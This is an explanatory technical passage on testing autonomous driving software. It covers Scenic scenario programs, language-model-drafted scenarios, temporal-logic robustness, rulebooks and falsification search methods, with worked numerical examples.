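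If the requirements were impossible to satisfy, the loop would never end, so Scenic stops after 2,000 attempts by default. With that limit, a program that accepts one scene in 1,000 fails on 13.5% of requests. Failed requests can also distort a soft requirement. Suppose a condition holds in one scene in 2,000 and the program requires it with probability 0.5. For each request, Scenic chooses at random whether to enforce the condition. When it does, it finds a suitable scene within the limit only 63% of the time. If the tester's script ignores the failures and requests another scene, Scenic makes a new random choice, and the condition holds in 39% of the resulting scenes instead of at least half.

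Fremont and colleagues found that every reasonable scenario they tried needed at most several hundred attempts to generate a starting scene, which took a few seconds. A requirement on the whole run takes far longer to satisfy because Scenic may have to simulate the run before rejecting it. If one run in 100 qualifies and each takes 30 seconds to simulate, a usable run takes 50 minutes on average.

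*Pruning* reduces the waste by excluding hopeless positions before sampling starts. Scenic can do this because it turns the program into a graph of random quantities and their dependencies, and because the ban on random `if` conditions outside behaviours keeps that graph fixed. Fremont and colleagues describe four methods:

- **Containment.** A car 2 m wide has its centre at least 1 m from its own edge. If the whole car must be on a road 7 m wide, Scenic needs to try only the middle 5 m for the centre.
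- **Orientation.** If the program requires an oncoming car within 40 m, Scenic keeps only the parts of each road that lie within 40 m of a section where traffic runs in a suitable direction. An isolated one-way street drops out.
- **Size.** Three lanes of traffic do not fit on a narrow road. Scenic keeps only those parts of it that are close enough to another road section to hold the rest of the group.
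- **Reachability.** A car that must enter an intersection within 10 seconds, at no more than 15 m/s, has to start within 150 m of it.

All four remove only positions that would certainly lead to rejection, so the final distribution stays the same. In the experiments, pruning cut the number of attempts by a factor of 3 or more in some cases. Pruning helps little with requirements that depend on how the road users interact, because Scenic treats the simulator's physics as a black box.

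### Test distributions and exposure distributions

The probabilities in a scenario program can mean two different things. In a *test distribution*, the tester chooses them to make testing productive, for example by making it rain in half the scenes because rain is difficult. In an *exposure distribution*, they represent how often things happen in actual driving. Fremont and colleagues recommend Scenic for both purposes, and the syntax is the same, so a reader can't tell from `Discrete({0: 0.8, 1: 0.2})` whether it rains a fifth of the time in some city or the tester simply chose that fraction.

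The difference matters when someone quotes a failure rate. In the original pedestrian program, without the extra requirement, 6.1% of runs end in a collision. If roads are really wet only 5% of the time, the figure falls to 2.2%. Every run begins with a pedestrian stepping out, so to get a risk per trip, the tester would also need to know how often that happens. A tester who knows the exposure distribution can reweight the test results to match it.

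Many programs mix the two meanings. The *Grand Theft Auto V* scenes had realistic car colours, but Fremont and colleagues made all the car models equally likely and spread the time of day evenly over 24 hours, even though real roads are busier at 5 p.m. than at 4 a.m. They trained a car detector on such scenes and measured its precision, the share of its detections that were really cars. Precision was 83.1% on the general mixture, 85.7% on sunny middays and 72.8% on rainy midnights. The gap between the last two is informative however rare rainy midnights are, but the 83.1% is an average over a mixture of conditions that no real town has.

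The same caution applies to their closed-loop test in CARLA. An example driving agent with no perception component turned right at an intersection while another car ran a red light. The agent violated the specification by coming within 5 m of that car in about 21% of 2,000 runs on one map and 17% on another. The distance between the cars when the light changed was drawn uniformly from 10 to 30 m, and most failures occurred when it was between 15 and 25 m. If the range had been 10 to 50 m, with no failures beyond 30 m, the same agent's failure rate on the first map would have been about 10% instead of 21%.

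### Where the numbers come from

Designers choose most of the numbers by judgement, usually as a uniform range. The effect of a uniform range depends on which quantity the designer varies. In the red-light test, the crossing car's speed was uniform between 5 and 12 m/s, so the median speed was 8.5 m/s. The designer could equally have varied the time the car takes to cover 60 m, which runs from 5 to 12 seconds over the same speeds. With a uniform time, the median speed would be 7.1 m/s. Either choice is fine for finding failures as long as the range covers the dangerous values, but the choice should be based on data when the goal is to estimate risk.

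Traffic recordings can supply some of that data, such as the distribution of distances between cars. They might also show how often a whole scenario occurs. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) uses a Scenic program as a query to find matching scenes in a labelled dataset. Counting the matches would give an estimate of exposure, but only for the places and times covered by the dataset. The method also handles only static scenes.

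Crash records are a popular source of scenarios, but they are poor evidence of exposure, which is how often vehicles encounter given conditions. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) sampled 100 cases from a US government database of 2,538 crash investigations. If a third of the crashes in such a database happened in rain, it would not follow that a third of driving happens in rain, because the database has no record of the wet journeys that ended safely.

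### Programs drafted by language models

Language models increasingly write the first drafts of scenario programs, including their probabilities. *ScenicNL* (Elmaaroufi, Shanker and colleagues, 2024) generated Scenic programs from reports of autonomous vehicle crashes in California. Such reports are often vague, and the programs represent the vagueness as distributions. If a report gives a car's speed as "about 25 mph", a program can use a range around that figure. But the report doesn't determine how wide the range should be, so the language model has to estimate the width.

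Ordinary prompting failed because there is little Scenic code for models to learn from, so Elmaaroufi and colleagues chained several models together with a compiler and a simulator. According to a later study, *David vs. Goliath*, they reported that 90% of the programs were syntactically correct. *David vs. Goliath* tested 13 models on 30 scenario descriptions. GPT-4o produced no valid program when it received only the description. With step-by-step guidance and similar examples, 87% of its programs compiled and 70% produced a simulation. Eleven researchers gave its simulations an average score of 52.8 out of 100, compared with 93.8 for the reference versions. Running successfully was a weak sign of quality, since one small model produced many working simulations that left out key elements of the description.

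*ChatScene* (2024) uses a language model to generate descriptions of dangerous situations. It breaks each description into parts, retrieves a matching piece of Scenic code for each part and assembles the pieces into a scenario. These scenarios caused more collisions than those of competing methods. Their distribution is designed for testing, so the collision rates do not measure how often such situations occur in real traffic.

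*Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder comparison, using 123 descriptions from UN vehicle regulations, US crash data and CARLA's public driving benchmark. Its method has the model write each program one component at a time, given the earlier components. With Gemini 3 Flash, 76% of the programs ran. Human evaluators rated how well those programs matched their descriptions at 76% on average, for an overall score of 58%. With the same model and descriptions, only 30% of ChatScene's programs ran, and 16% of those from the *David vs. Goliath* framework. Chat2Scenic's programs did best on weather and time of day (96%) and roads (91%), and worst on objects and road users (58%), which matter most in a collision test.

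Newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies, so the share of programs that fail to run has probably fallen. Simpler methods also give good results if people check the drafts. *ScenicRules* (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a description of Scenic's structure and a few examples, and reports that each program took about 30 seconds and typically needed only minor corrections.

These success rates measure whether a program runs and resembles its description, not whether its probabilities are sensible. Gao and colleagues' system uses a second prompt to identify the map, weather and car model in the description. If it can't identify one with enough confidence, it uses a default (the map Town05, clear weather at noon, or a Lincoln sedan). A description that doesn't mention the weather therefore produces a program in which the probability of rain is zero, and an evaluator comparing the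 scene with the description would find nothing wrong.

*PlannerForge* (2026), a tool for testing motion planners, uses a language model only to interpret the request and pick the ego vehicle, while conventional software builds the roads and traffic. This prevents the model from inventing impossible roads, but here too a preset default replaces any setting that the model omits or gets wrong. *FaultGene* (2026) uses a model to add a fault to an existing Scenic program, then compares a video of the new run with one of a version that engineers wrote by hand. This comparison of single runs can't reveal whether the edit has changed a probability.

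A tester can check these probabilities by sampling starting scenes and counting how often each condition appears. Drawing 1,000 scenes usually takes little time because it doesn't require the simulator, and that is enough to measure a 20% share of rain to within about 2.5 percentage points. The counts would show both the clear-noon default and the drop in rain caused by a requirement on the starting scene. For requirements that Scenic checks during the run, the tester also has to record the weather and road type of every discarded simulation.

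## Stating safety requirements in temporal logic

Because the specification determines which traces count as failures, a mistake in it can make a dangerous system look safe or a sound one look faulty. Most falsification tools take specifications written in a temporal logic.

### Signals, predicates and time bounds

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, describes a trace as a set of *signals*. A signal is a quantity with a value at every moment, such as the ego vehicle's speed. A *predicate* compares a signal with a constant, for example "speed < 14 m/s". Predicates combine through "not", "and" and "or", and three further operators add time:

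- **G[a,b] φ** ("always") means that φ holds at every moment between a and b seconds from now.
- **F[a,b] φ** ("eventually") means that φ holds at some moment in that window.
- **φ U[a,b] ψ** ("until") means that ψ becomes true at some moment in the window and φ holds up to then.

An operator without a time window applies to the rest of the trace. The rule that the ego vehicle always stays more than 2 m from any pedestrian is written G (distance > 2). The formula (speed < 0.1) U (crossing clear) requires a car to stand still until a crossing is clear.

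Metric temporal logic (MTL) predates STL and has the same operators and time bounds. Its basic statements are simply true or false, such as "the light is red", whereas STL's are inequalities on real-valued signals. The difference is less clear in falsification tools. VerifAI, for example, accepts MTL formulas but assigns a number to each basic statement, as STL does.

An STL formula has a Boolean semantics, which gives true or false, and a quantitative semantics, which gives the robustness, written ρ. The definitions below follow *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026).

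| Formula | Holds at time t if | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| f > c | f(t) > c | f(t) − c |
| not φ | φ fails at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | both hold at t | min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
| φ or ψ | at least one holds at t | max(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
| G[a,b] φ | φ holds at every t′ in [t+a, t+b] | minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over the window |
| F[a,b] φ | φ holds at some t′ in [t+a, t+b] | maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over the window |
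| φ U[a,b] ψ | ψ holds at some t′ in the window, and φ holds from t to t′ | maximum over t′ of min(ρ(ψ, t′), lowest ρ(φ) from t to t′) |

"If φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ", so its robustness is max(−ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)). A positive value means the implication holds at time t, a negative value means it is violated, and zero is inconclusive.

Definitions of "until" differ on whether φ must still hold at the instant when ψ becomes true. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues require this, but *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does not. Under the stricter definition, "the light is red until it is green" can never be true, because the light would have to be both colours at once.

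### Robustness of the braking example

In the earlier example, a car travelling at 12 m/s brakes for a pedestrian, and the Scenic program records the clearance between them. The requirement not to hit the pedestrian is G (clearance > 0), and its robustness is the smallest clearance in the trace. With the pedestrian 20 m ahead, the car needs 16.3 m to stop on a dry road and 24 m on a wet one, so

ρ(dry) = 20 − 16.3 = **+3.7 m** and ρ(wet) = 20 − 24 = **−4.0 m**.

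If the tester demands 2 m of clearance instead, both values drop by 2 m.

The value of −4 m depends on how the program measures clearance. The program subtracts positions along the road, so the clearance turns negative once the front of the car has passed the pedestrian. This assumes that the simulator lets the car keep moving after the impact. If the program instead measured the distance between the outlines of the car and the pedestrian, which is never negative, a gentle bump and a crash at 40 km/h would both score 0.

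Time windows need the same care. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a standard test problem in which a car's speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. In one of their runs, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the window and passes 120 shortly afterwards, yet the trace satisfies the formula with a robustness of about +0.4. A window can also be empty, as when a run ends after 10 seconds but the rule states what must always hold between seconds 12 and 15. Zeng and colleagues follow the usual convention and give this case a robustness of plus infinity, so a simulation that stops early by accident can receive the highest possible robustness.

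### A requirement with a deadline

Suppose the car must stop within 3 seconds of a pedestrian entering its lane. A first attempt is

G (pedestrian in lane → F[0,3] (speed < 0.5)),

with speed in m/s. In the braking example the pedestrian steps out at time 0. On the dry road the car stops after 0.5 + 12/7 = 2.2 s. The best speed margin in the window is 0.5 − 0, so the robustness is +0.5 m/s. On the wet road it needs 0.5 + 12/4 = 3.5 s and is still moving at 2 m/s when the deadline passes, which gives 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 m/s.

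No car can score above +0.5 here, however early it stops. *Time robustness* instead measures how early or late a car meets the requirement. The dry-road car drops below 0.5 m/s 0.86 s before the deadline, and the wet-road car does so 0.38 s after it. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) argues for such measures with the example of two cars that must reach 80 km/h within 10 seconds, where one reaches it early and the other only just in time.

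The deadline can't replace the distance rule. If the pedestrian is 46 m away on a wet road, the car stops 22 m short but still violates the deadline by 1.5 m/s. If the pedestrian is 16 m away on a dry road, the car meets the deadline but hits the pedestrian. The formula also applies to anyone standing in the lane at any distance, so a tester would have to add a condition such as "within 50 m ahead".

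### Mixed units

The calculation above treated "pedestrian in lane" as simply true, but a quantitative monitor needs a number for it. A natural choice is the pedestrian's distance in metres from the edge of the lane. Because "if … then" takes a maximum, the wet-road run scores max(−1.8, −1.5) = −1.5, which is a speed, when the pedestrian is 1.8 m inside the lane. When the pedestrian is only 0.3 m inside, it scores max(−0.3, −1.5) = −0.3, which is a distance.

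One predicate can also keep another from affecting the robustness at all. Take the rule "distance > 2 m and time to collision > 1.5 s", and a car moving at 10 m/s with a pedestrian 20 m ahead. The margins are 18 m and 0.5 s. The robustness is the smaller number, 0.5, so the distance has no influence on it. If the tester records time in milliseconds, the margins become 18 and 500, and the robustness is 18, which depends only on the distance. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. Their example requires a car's speed to exceed 20 whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The engine term can reach the thousands while the speed term stays in the tens.

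Mixing signals with different units leaves the verdict correct, because changing units never changes the value's sign. But it distorts the value's size, which active samplers use to choose their next test case. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) notes that a value that mixes units has no direct physical meaning, and suggests dividing each signal by its known operating range.

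Dividing the final result by one common range does not help. In an example from *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023), a speed margin of 45 shrinks to about 0.02 because the common range must also cover engine speeds. Dividing by 50, the largest value this speed margin can take, gives 0.9. Zeng and colleagues likewise give each predicate its own scale. Someone still has to choose the scales, and that choice determines how many metres of margin count the same as one second.

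### Distances between centres, and cars that never move

In the VerifAI experiments reported in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) required the centres of the ego vehicle and other vehicles to stay at least 5 m apart. They describe the resulting counterexamples as approximately collisions or near-collisions. The accuracy of this approximation depends on the vehicles' relative position and heading. For two cars 4.5 m long and 2 m wide, a 5 m distance between centres leaves a gap of 0.5 m when one follows the other, and 1.75 m when one approaches the other's side at a right angle. Two cars driving normally side by side in lanes 3.5 m wide violate the rule by 1.5 m.

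The rule misses crashes with longer vehicles. When the car hits the back of a 12 m bus, their centres are 8.25 m apart, so the robustness is +3.25 m.

Zeng and colleagues measure the distance along the lane from the front of one vehicle to the rear of the next, which works for following but not for crossing traffic. *ScenicRules*, the Berkeley benchmark, uses the shortest distance between the vehicles' outlines. That distance is zero in any collision, so *ScenicRules* scores collisions by kinetic energy. It scores leaving the road by the area of the car that is off the road, plus a term that keeps growing as the car moves further away, because the area stops increasing once the whole car is off the road.

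Even with a perfect distance measure, a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies G (distance > 2) unless someone drives up to it. To rule this out, testers usually add a second requirement, such as F[0,60] (car in target area), but a fallen tree across the road makes it impossible to satisfy both. Software can check a set of formulas for contradictions by determining whether any signal satisfies all of them, and *STLSat* (2026) presents an improved method for doing so. These two requirements would pass that check, because a car on an empty road can satisfy both. They conflict only in some situations, and the tester has to say which requirement matters more in those.

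### Ranking requirements with rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, proposed specifying behavior with rulebooks, which they used on the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy. A *rule* assigns each trace a number that is zero if the trace complies and otherwise increases with the severity of the violation. For a speed limit, this number could be the time the car spent above the limit. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with a ranking, which may leave some pairs unranked. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of an unranked pair.

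Ranking the rules also ranks the traces. Trace x is at least as good as trace y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that y violates more than x.

In a simplified version of an example from Censi and colleagues, an obstacle stands in the lane and the car has three options:

| Trace | Car stays blocked | Too close to obstacle | Crosses lane line |
|---|---|---|---|
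| Stop behind the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pass with room to spare | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rule against staying blocked outranks the other two, so both ways of passing are better than stopping. Squeezing past is worse on clearance, and passing with room is worse on lane keeping. Those two rules are not ranked against each other, and no higher-ranked rule separates the traces, so the rulebook does not order them. Censi and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it leaves the choice to the car's designers. A regulator could settle it by ranking clearance above lane keeping, which makes passing with room the better trace, or by choosing the opposite ranking, which makes it the worse one.

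A weighted sum of penalties would always produce an order, but enough small violations can outweigh a serious one. A sufficiently smooth and punctual ride might then offset a collision. A strict ranking of the rules prevents this.

Falsification reverses this preference because it searches for the worst traces. When Viswanadha and colleagues' sampler finds two counterexamples that the rulebook does not rank against each other, it keeps both.

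ScenicRules also reduces the outcome to a single *error value*. Each rule has a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules ranked below it, and the error value is the sum of the weights of all violated rules. Violating one rule therefore outweighs violating any combination of the rules ranked below it. The error value also compares traces that the rulebook leaves unordered. Suppose a rule about path length ranks below both clearance and lane keeping in the example. Clearance and lane keeping then weigh 2 each, and the two ways of passing tie. If someone adds a comfort rule below lane keeping only, crossing the line weighs 4 while squeezing past still weighs 2, although nobody has decided that lane keeping matters more than clearance.

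### The ScenicRules benchmark

ScenicRules combines Scenic programs with a rulebook of 19 rules in seven groups. By default, rules that directly affect safety, such as those against collisions, come first. Rules about keeping to the road come next, then rules that make traffic safer but aren't critical, such as clearance from other vehicles. Rules about predictable behaviour and precautions against future risks follow, and progress and passenger comfort come last. Users can reorder whole groups, for example to put progress above keeping to the road for an ambulance on duty.

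The benchmark has 227 scenarios. Of these, 200 cover ordinary manoeuvres by the ego vehicle and two other cars, and half of these scenarios also include a pedestrian. An algorithm picked the 200 from 4,848 possible combinations so that each omitted combination differs from a chosen one in at most two features. The other 27 scenarios reconstruct near-accidents from California collision reports.

The benchmark's developers tested two systems in the MetaDrive simulator. One was a simple rule-based planner that follows a given path. The other was a policy included with MetaDrive, whose makers trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. An active sampler chose 30 test cases per scenario.

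| Scenarios | System | Runs that violate at least one rule | Average error value (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, cars only | rule-based | 76.6% | 0.127 |
| | PPO | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Ordinary, with pedestrian | rule-based | 86.4% | 0.124 |
| | PPO | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, cars only | rule-based | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| | PPO | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrian or cyclist | rule-based | 98.0% | 0.265 |
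| | PPO | 92.7% | 0.105 |

Uncomfortable braking counts as a violation just as a collision does, so high violation percentages do not necessarily mean dangerous driving. The error values are more informative. They show that the learned policy did somewhat worse than the planner in ordinary traffic but much better in near-accidents, where the percentages differ by only a few points. Neither system is close to a modern commercial one, so the results are mainly evidence that the rules can be used to distinguish failures. In one scenario, for instance, an oncoming car turns left across the ego vehicle's path. The ego vehicle hit the car in one run and swerved off the road to avoid it in another.

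To test whether the ranking matches human judgement, the developers compared it with an existing dataset in which people had chosen between pairs of trajectories in 92 situations. The rulebook agreed with the majority in 81% of cases. A typical individual annotator agrees with the majority about 84% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. In one of the disagreements, pedestrians walked up close to the car. The clearance rule ignores who reduced the clearance, so the rulebook preferred a swerve that increased it. Most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

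Small changes to the wording of rules also changed the results. The original rule about the correct side of the road applies to the car's whole outline. When the developers checked only its centre point, the preference changed for 69 pairs, and a different rule decided the outcome in 171 cases. Another variant classified nearby vehicles as front, left or right by the car's heading instead of its future path. This changed the preference for only 23 pairs, but changed the deciding rule in 251 cases. An engineer who uses the violated rule to diagnose a fault would therefore often look in a different place, even when the preference is the same.

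### Traffic law as a specification

Traffic law is an obvious source of requirements, and it covers much that a collision rule ignores, such as running a red light at an empty junction. Some of it translates well. German law says that the distance to the vehicle ahead must be large enough to stop safely even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025) uses an established formalization based on reaction time and braking limits. The required distance is the ego vehicle's stopping distance minus that of the vehicle ahead:

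d = v·t + v² / (2a) − v₁² / (2a₁),

where v₁ and a₁ are the speed and braking rate of the vehicle ahead. If both vehicles travel at 12 m/s, the ego vehicle reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 7 m/s², and the other brakes at 8 m/s², the distance is 6 + 10.3 − 9 = 7.3 m. With a reaction time of 1 s it is 13.3 m. The law doesn't supply these numbers, so whoever writes the formula must.

*LawBreaker*, by Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), was the first large attempt to test driving software against a national traffic code. It describes the law from the driver's point of view, with signals such as "traffic light ahead", so the same formula works on any map. Sun and colleagues could express 57 of the 60 relevant Chinese rules. One of the exceptions was a duty to obey ferry staff. They could test only 24, mostly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway crossings. Two versions of Baidu's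 Apollo, which were given exact object positions instead of having to perceive them, violated 14 of the 24 between them, and 173 of the test cases ended in accidents. The newer version violated more rules than the older one, which Sun and colleagues attribute to a deep-learning component that made it drive more aggressively.

Such counts depend on the thresholds. Under Chinese law, vehicles that have crossed the stop line when the light turns yellow may continue. In LawBreaker's version, a car that is within 3.5 m of the line but has not reached it must almost stop within three time steps. A car travelling at 12 m/s needs over 10 m to stop on a dry road, even with no reaction delay. If it braked 3.5 m before the line, it would stop about 7 m past it, inside the junction, but if it drove on, it would violate the rule.

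Duties towards other road users are harder still. To yield is to avoid making someone else brake or swerve, which depends on what that person would have done otherwise. LawBreaker's formula for junctions without traffic lights replaces this with a condition on the car's own speed:

F[0,2] ((speed < 0.5) U (no priority vehicle ahead)).

A driver who eases off early and lets the other car through without stopping can violate the formula. The disputed definition of "until" also matters. Under the stricter version, which LawBreaker adopts, the car must almost stop even when the junction is empty, whereas the looser version requires nothing in that case. Separate code settles the hardest question, who has priority, and supplies the answer to the formula as a single signal. Richer logics can at least refer to particular vehicles. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan,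 Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) lets a formula name a vehicle and the place where it was earlier, which is useful for describing overtaking.

A formula can also omit the legal duty altogether. Chinese law allows vehicles to pass on green, provided that turning vehicles do not hinder pedestrians who are crossing. LawBreaker's published formula turns this permission into an obligation, requiring the car to start moving within two time steps if the light is green and no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead. When a pedestrian with priority is ahead, the condition is false and the formula holds automatically, so a car that turns into the pedestrian satisfies it. Detecting this failure would require a separate rule, such as one against collisions.

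People are poor at spotting such gaps. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some familiar with formal methods, whether sets of STL constraints would keep an agent safe and let it finish a simple capture-the-flag game. Their average accuracy was 45%, and they tended to approve faulty specifications.

Language models now do part of the translation. Zeng and colleagues use one to draft STL formulas that describe dangerous scenarios, and a type checker returns errors for the model to fix. The checker verifies, for example, that each clause states which road user it may change. A well-formed formula can still express the wrong requirement, so the checker would not have caught the problem with the green light.

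In *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn the text of a law into conditions and a forbidden region, such as a crosswalk while a pedestrian is on it. A vehicle violates the law if it enters the region while the conditions hold. They compared their tool, SLaFE, with earlier ones on ten Chinese and US rules, using Apollo 7.0 and three hours of computing time per method. LawBreaker found violations of two rules, and ABLE, a later tool, found violations of three. VioHawk, which also works with regions, found violations of nine, and SLaFE found violations of all ten. Apollo could therefore violate all ten rules, including the eight for which LawBreaker had found no violation.

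Nine of the ten rules, such as the ban on parking within 20 feet of a crosswalk, concern places and signals. SLaFE found a violation of each within eight minutes. It took more than 20 minutes to find a violation of the tenth, which prohibits an overtaking vehicle from affecting the driving of vehicles in the adjacent lane.

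## Searching for simulations that violate a requirement

A falsification tool treats the search for a counterexample as a minimization problem. Let x be a test case, S(x) the trace that the simulator produces from it, and ρ(φ, S(x)) the robustness of that trace, which is negative when the trace violates the specification φ. The tool tries to find

min over x of ρ(φ, S(x))

and can stop as soon as it reaches a negative value. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) traces this approach to a 2009 paper by Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas. In the braking example, ρ is the smallest clearance between the car and the pedestrian, so the tool looks for the combination of gap and road surface that makes the clearance as small as possible.

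The tool has no formula for S, so it can run the simulator and read the result, but it can't compute which small change to x would lower the score. Robustness also changes abruptly, because the moment or vehicle that determines the minimum can switch. Falsification tools therefore use search methods that need only the scores.

The same program can also search for runs that satisfy φ if the tester replaces φ with "not φ", because every counterexample to "not φ" satisfies φ. Dreossi and colleagues used this method to find training settings under which a neural network learned to drive a simulated car up a steep hill.

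### Searching features instead of pixels

VerifAI has four parts: a description of the features to vary, a sampler that picks their values, a monitor that scores each trace, and the error table. The simulator is a separate program that receives test cases and returns traces over a network connection, so testers can use the same search with different simulators.

The features are quantities a person might use to describe the scene. VerifAI's *Basic Usage* describes a version of the traffic-cone scenario with 13 numbers, whereas an 800 × 600-pixel colour image contains 1.44 million.

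Features also make counterexamples easier to understand. An engineer is more likely to identify a possible fault from "the cones were in front of an orange car" than from a list of pixel values.

The disadvantage is that the search can find only failures that its features can express. In the documentation's example, the red component of the car's colour varies from 0.5 to 1, green from 0.25 to 0.75 and blue from 0 to 0.5. These limits allow mostly oranges, browns and dull yellows, so the search could never find a fault involving a bright blue car.

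In a Scenic program, the tester decides which values VerifAI controls. Scenic draws an ordinary `Range` itself, at random. To search over the braking example with the cross-entropy sampler, the tester would write:

```
param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'
wet = VerifaiOptions({0: 0.8, 1: 0.2})
gap = VerifaiRange(16, 46)
```

An example program in *ScenicRules* lets VerifAI choose the ego vehicle's speed and braking force, the other car's speed, and the distance at which the ego vehicle starts to brake. Scenic still picks the intersection and the starting positions at random. An active sampler could therefore learn that high speeds are dangerous in this program, but not that a particular intersection is. The scores are also noisy, because the same four values can lead to a crash at one intersection and a safe run at another.

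### Random and Halton sampling

The uniform random sampler draws each test case independently. In the braking example, 6.1% of test cases end in a collision, so the first collision occurs after 16 runs on average.

Random variation can also help answer questions other than whether a system ever fails. In March 2017, in Tempe, Arizona, a human driver turning left hit an autonomous car that was going straight, after stopped traffic had hidden the two cars from each other. Dreossi and colleagues wrote a simplified version of the crash in Scenic and simulated it from random starting positions. Such simulations can be used to find how early a "smart intersection" would have to warn the autonomous car for it to avoid the crash reliably.

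Independent draws tend to cluster in some places and leave gaps in others. A *Halton sequence* spreads the test cases more evenly. To get the first feature's value for run n, the sampler writes n in base 2, reverses the digits and puts them after the point. For example, run 6 is 110 in binary, which becomes 0.011, or 3/8. The first seven values are 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 7/8, so each new value falls in a gap left by the earlier ones. The second feature uses base 3, the third base 5, and so on through the prime numbers.

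In the braking example, suppose base 2 sets the gap and base 3 sets the road surface, with values above 0.8 meaning a wet road. The first seven runs are all safe and on dry roads. In run 8, the values are 1/16 for the gap and 8/9 for the surface, which place the pedestrian 17.9 m ahead on a wet road. The car hits the pedestrian.

The values are spread less evenly when there are many features. With 13 features, the last two use bases 37 and 41. In run n, for the first 36 runs, their values are n/37 and n/41, so both rise together and no run combines a low value of one with a high value of the other.

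### Simulated annealing and Bayesian optimization

VerifAI's *Search Techniques* classifies random and Halton sampling as passive, and it classifies simulated annealing, cross-entropy and Bayesian optimization as active. Dreossi and colleagues' 2019 paper listed simulated annealing with the passive samplers, but the algorithm depends on the scores of earlier simulations.

Simulated annealing starts from one test case and proposes a small change to it. If the robustness falls, the sampler accepts the change. If the robustness rises by Δ, the sampler accepts the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that it gradually lowers. A change that increases the clearance by 3 m has a 55% chance of acceptance when T is 5, but only a 5% chance when T is 1. Early on, accepting increases lets the search leave an area where no run fails but every small change raises the robustness.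 Later, the search settles into the best area it has found. PSY-TaLiRo, a Python version of the older S-TaLiRo toolbox, offers a variant called dual annealing.

Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the robustness scores so far. For any untested case, the model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty. The sampler uses both to choose the next test case, commonly by subtracting twice the uncertainty from the prediction and picking the case with the lowest result. If the model predicts 3 ± 1 m for one case and 5 ± 4 m for another, the results are 1 m and −3 m, so the sampler picks the second, more uncertain case.

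This method suits slow simulators because it gets a lot of information from each run. But the time needed to fit the model grows roughly with the cube of the number of runs, and the usual models work best with a modest number of features and a score that changes smoothly. Robustness often jumps, for example when a car just makes it through a traffic light instead of stopping. Part-X, one of the algorithms in PSY-TaLiRo, handles these jumps by dividing the search space into regions and fitting a separate model to each.

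### Three cross-entropy updates by hand

Reuven Rubinstein developed the cross-entropy method for simulating rare events. He was also a co-author of its standard introduction, De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*. The method keeps a probability distribution over test cases and moves it towards those with low scores. In its textbook form, each round has four steps:

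1. Draw a batch of test cases from the current distribution and simulate them.
2. Keep the fraction with the lowest robustness, called the *elite*.
3. Find the distribution that best fits the elite.
4. Blend it with the old distribution, to avoid overreacting to one batch.

The last step follows the rule in the tutorial *Stochastic optimization*: new value = α × elite value + (1 − α) × old value. The tutorial applies this rule to the centre and width of a bell curve. VerifAI instead divides each feature's range into equal *buckets* and keeps a probability for each bucket.

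In the braking example, let the gap have five buckets of 6 m each, the elite be the lowest-scoring fifth of the runs, and α be 0.5. To remove sampling noise, suppose each batch is so large that its proportions match the probabilities exactly.

In the first batch, the elite consists of all runs with a clearance below 4.2 m. These are the dry runs with a gap under 20.5 m and the wet runs with a gap under 28.2 m. Wet roads make up 41% of the elite, compared with 20% of the batch, so the new probability of a wet road is 0.5 × 0.41 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.30. The shortest gaps, from 16 to 22 m, make up 79% of the elite, and their probability rises from 0.20 to 0.50. Two more rounds give the following results:

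| | Wet road | Gap 16–22 m | Gap 22–28 m | Runs that end in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 6% |
| After update 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 19% |
| After update 2 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 45% |
| After update 3 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 70% |

The 70% measures the success of the search, not the danger of the car.

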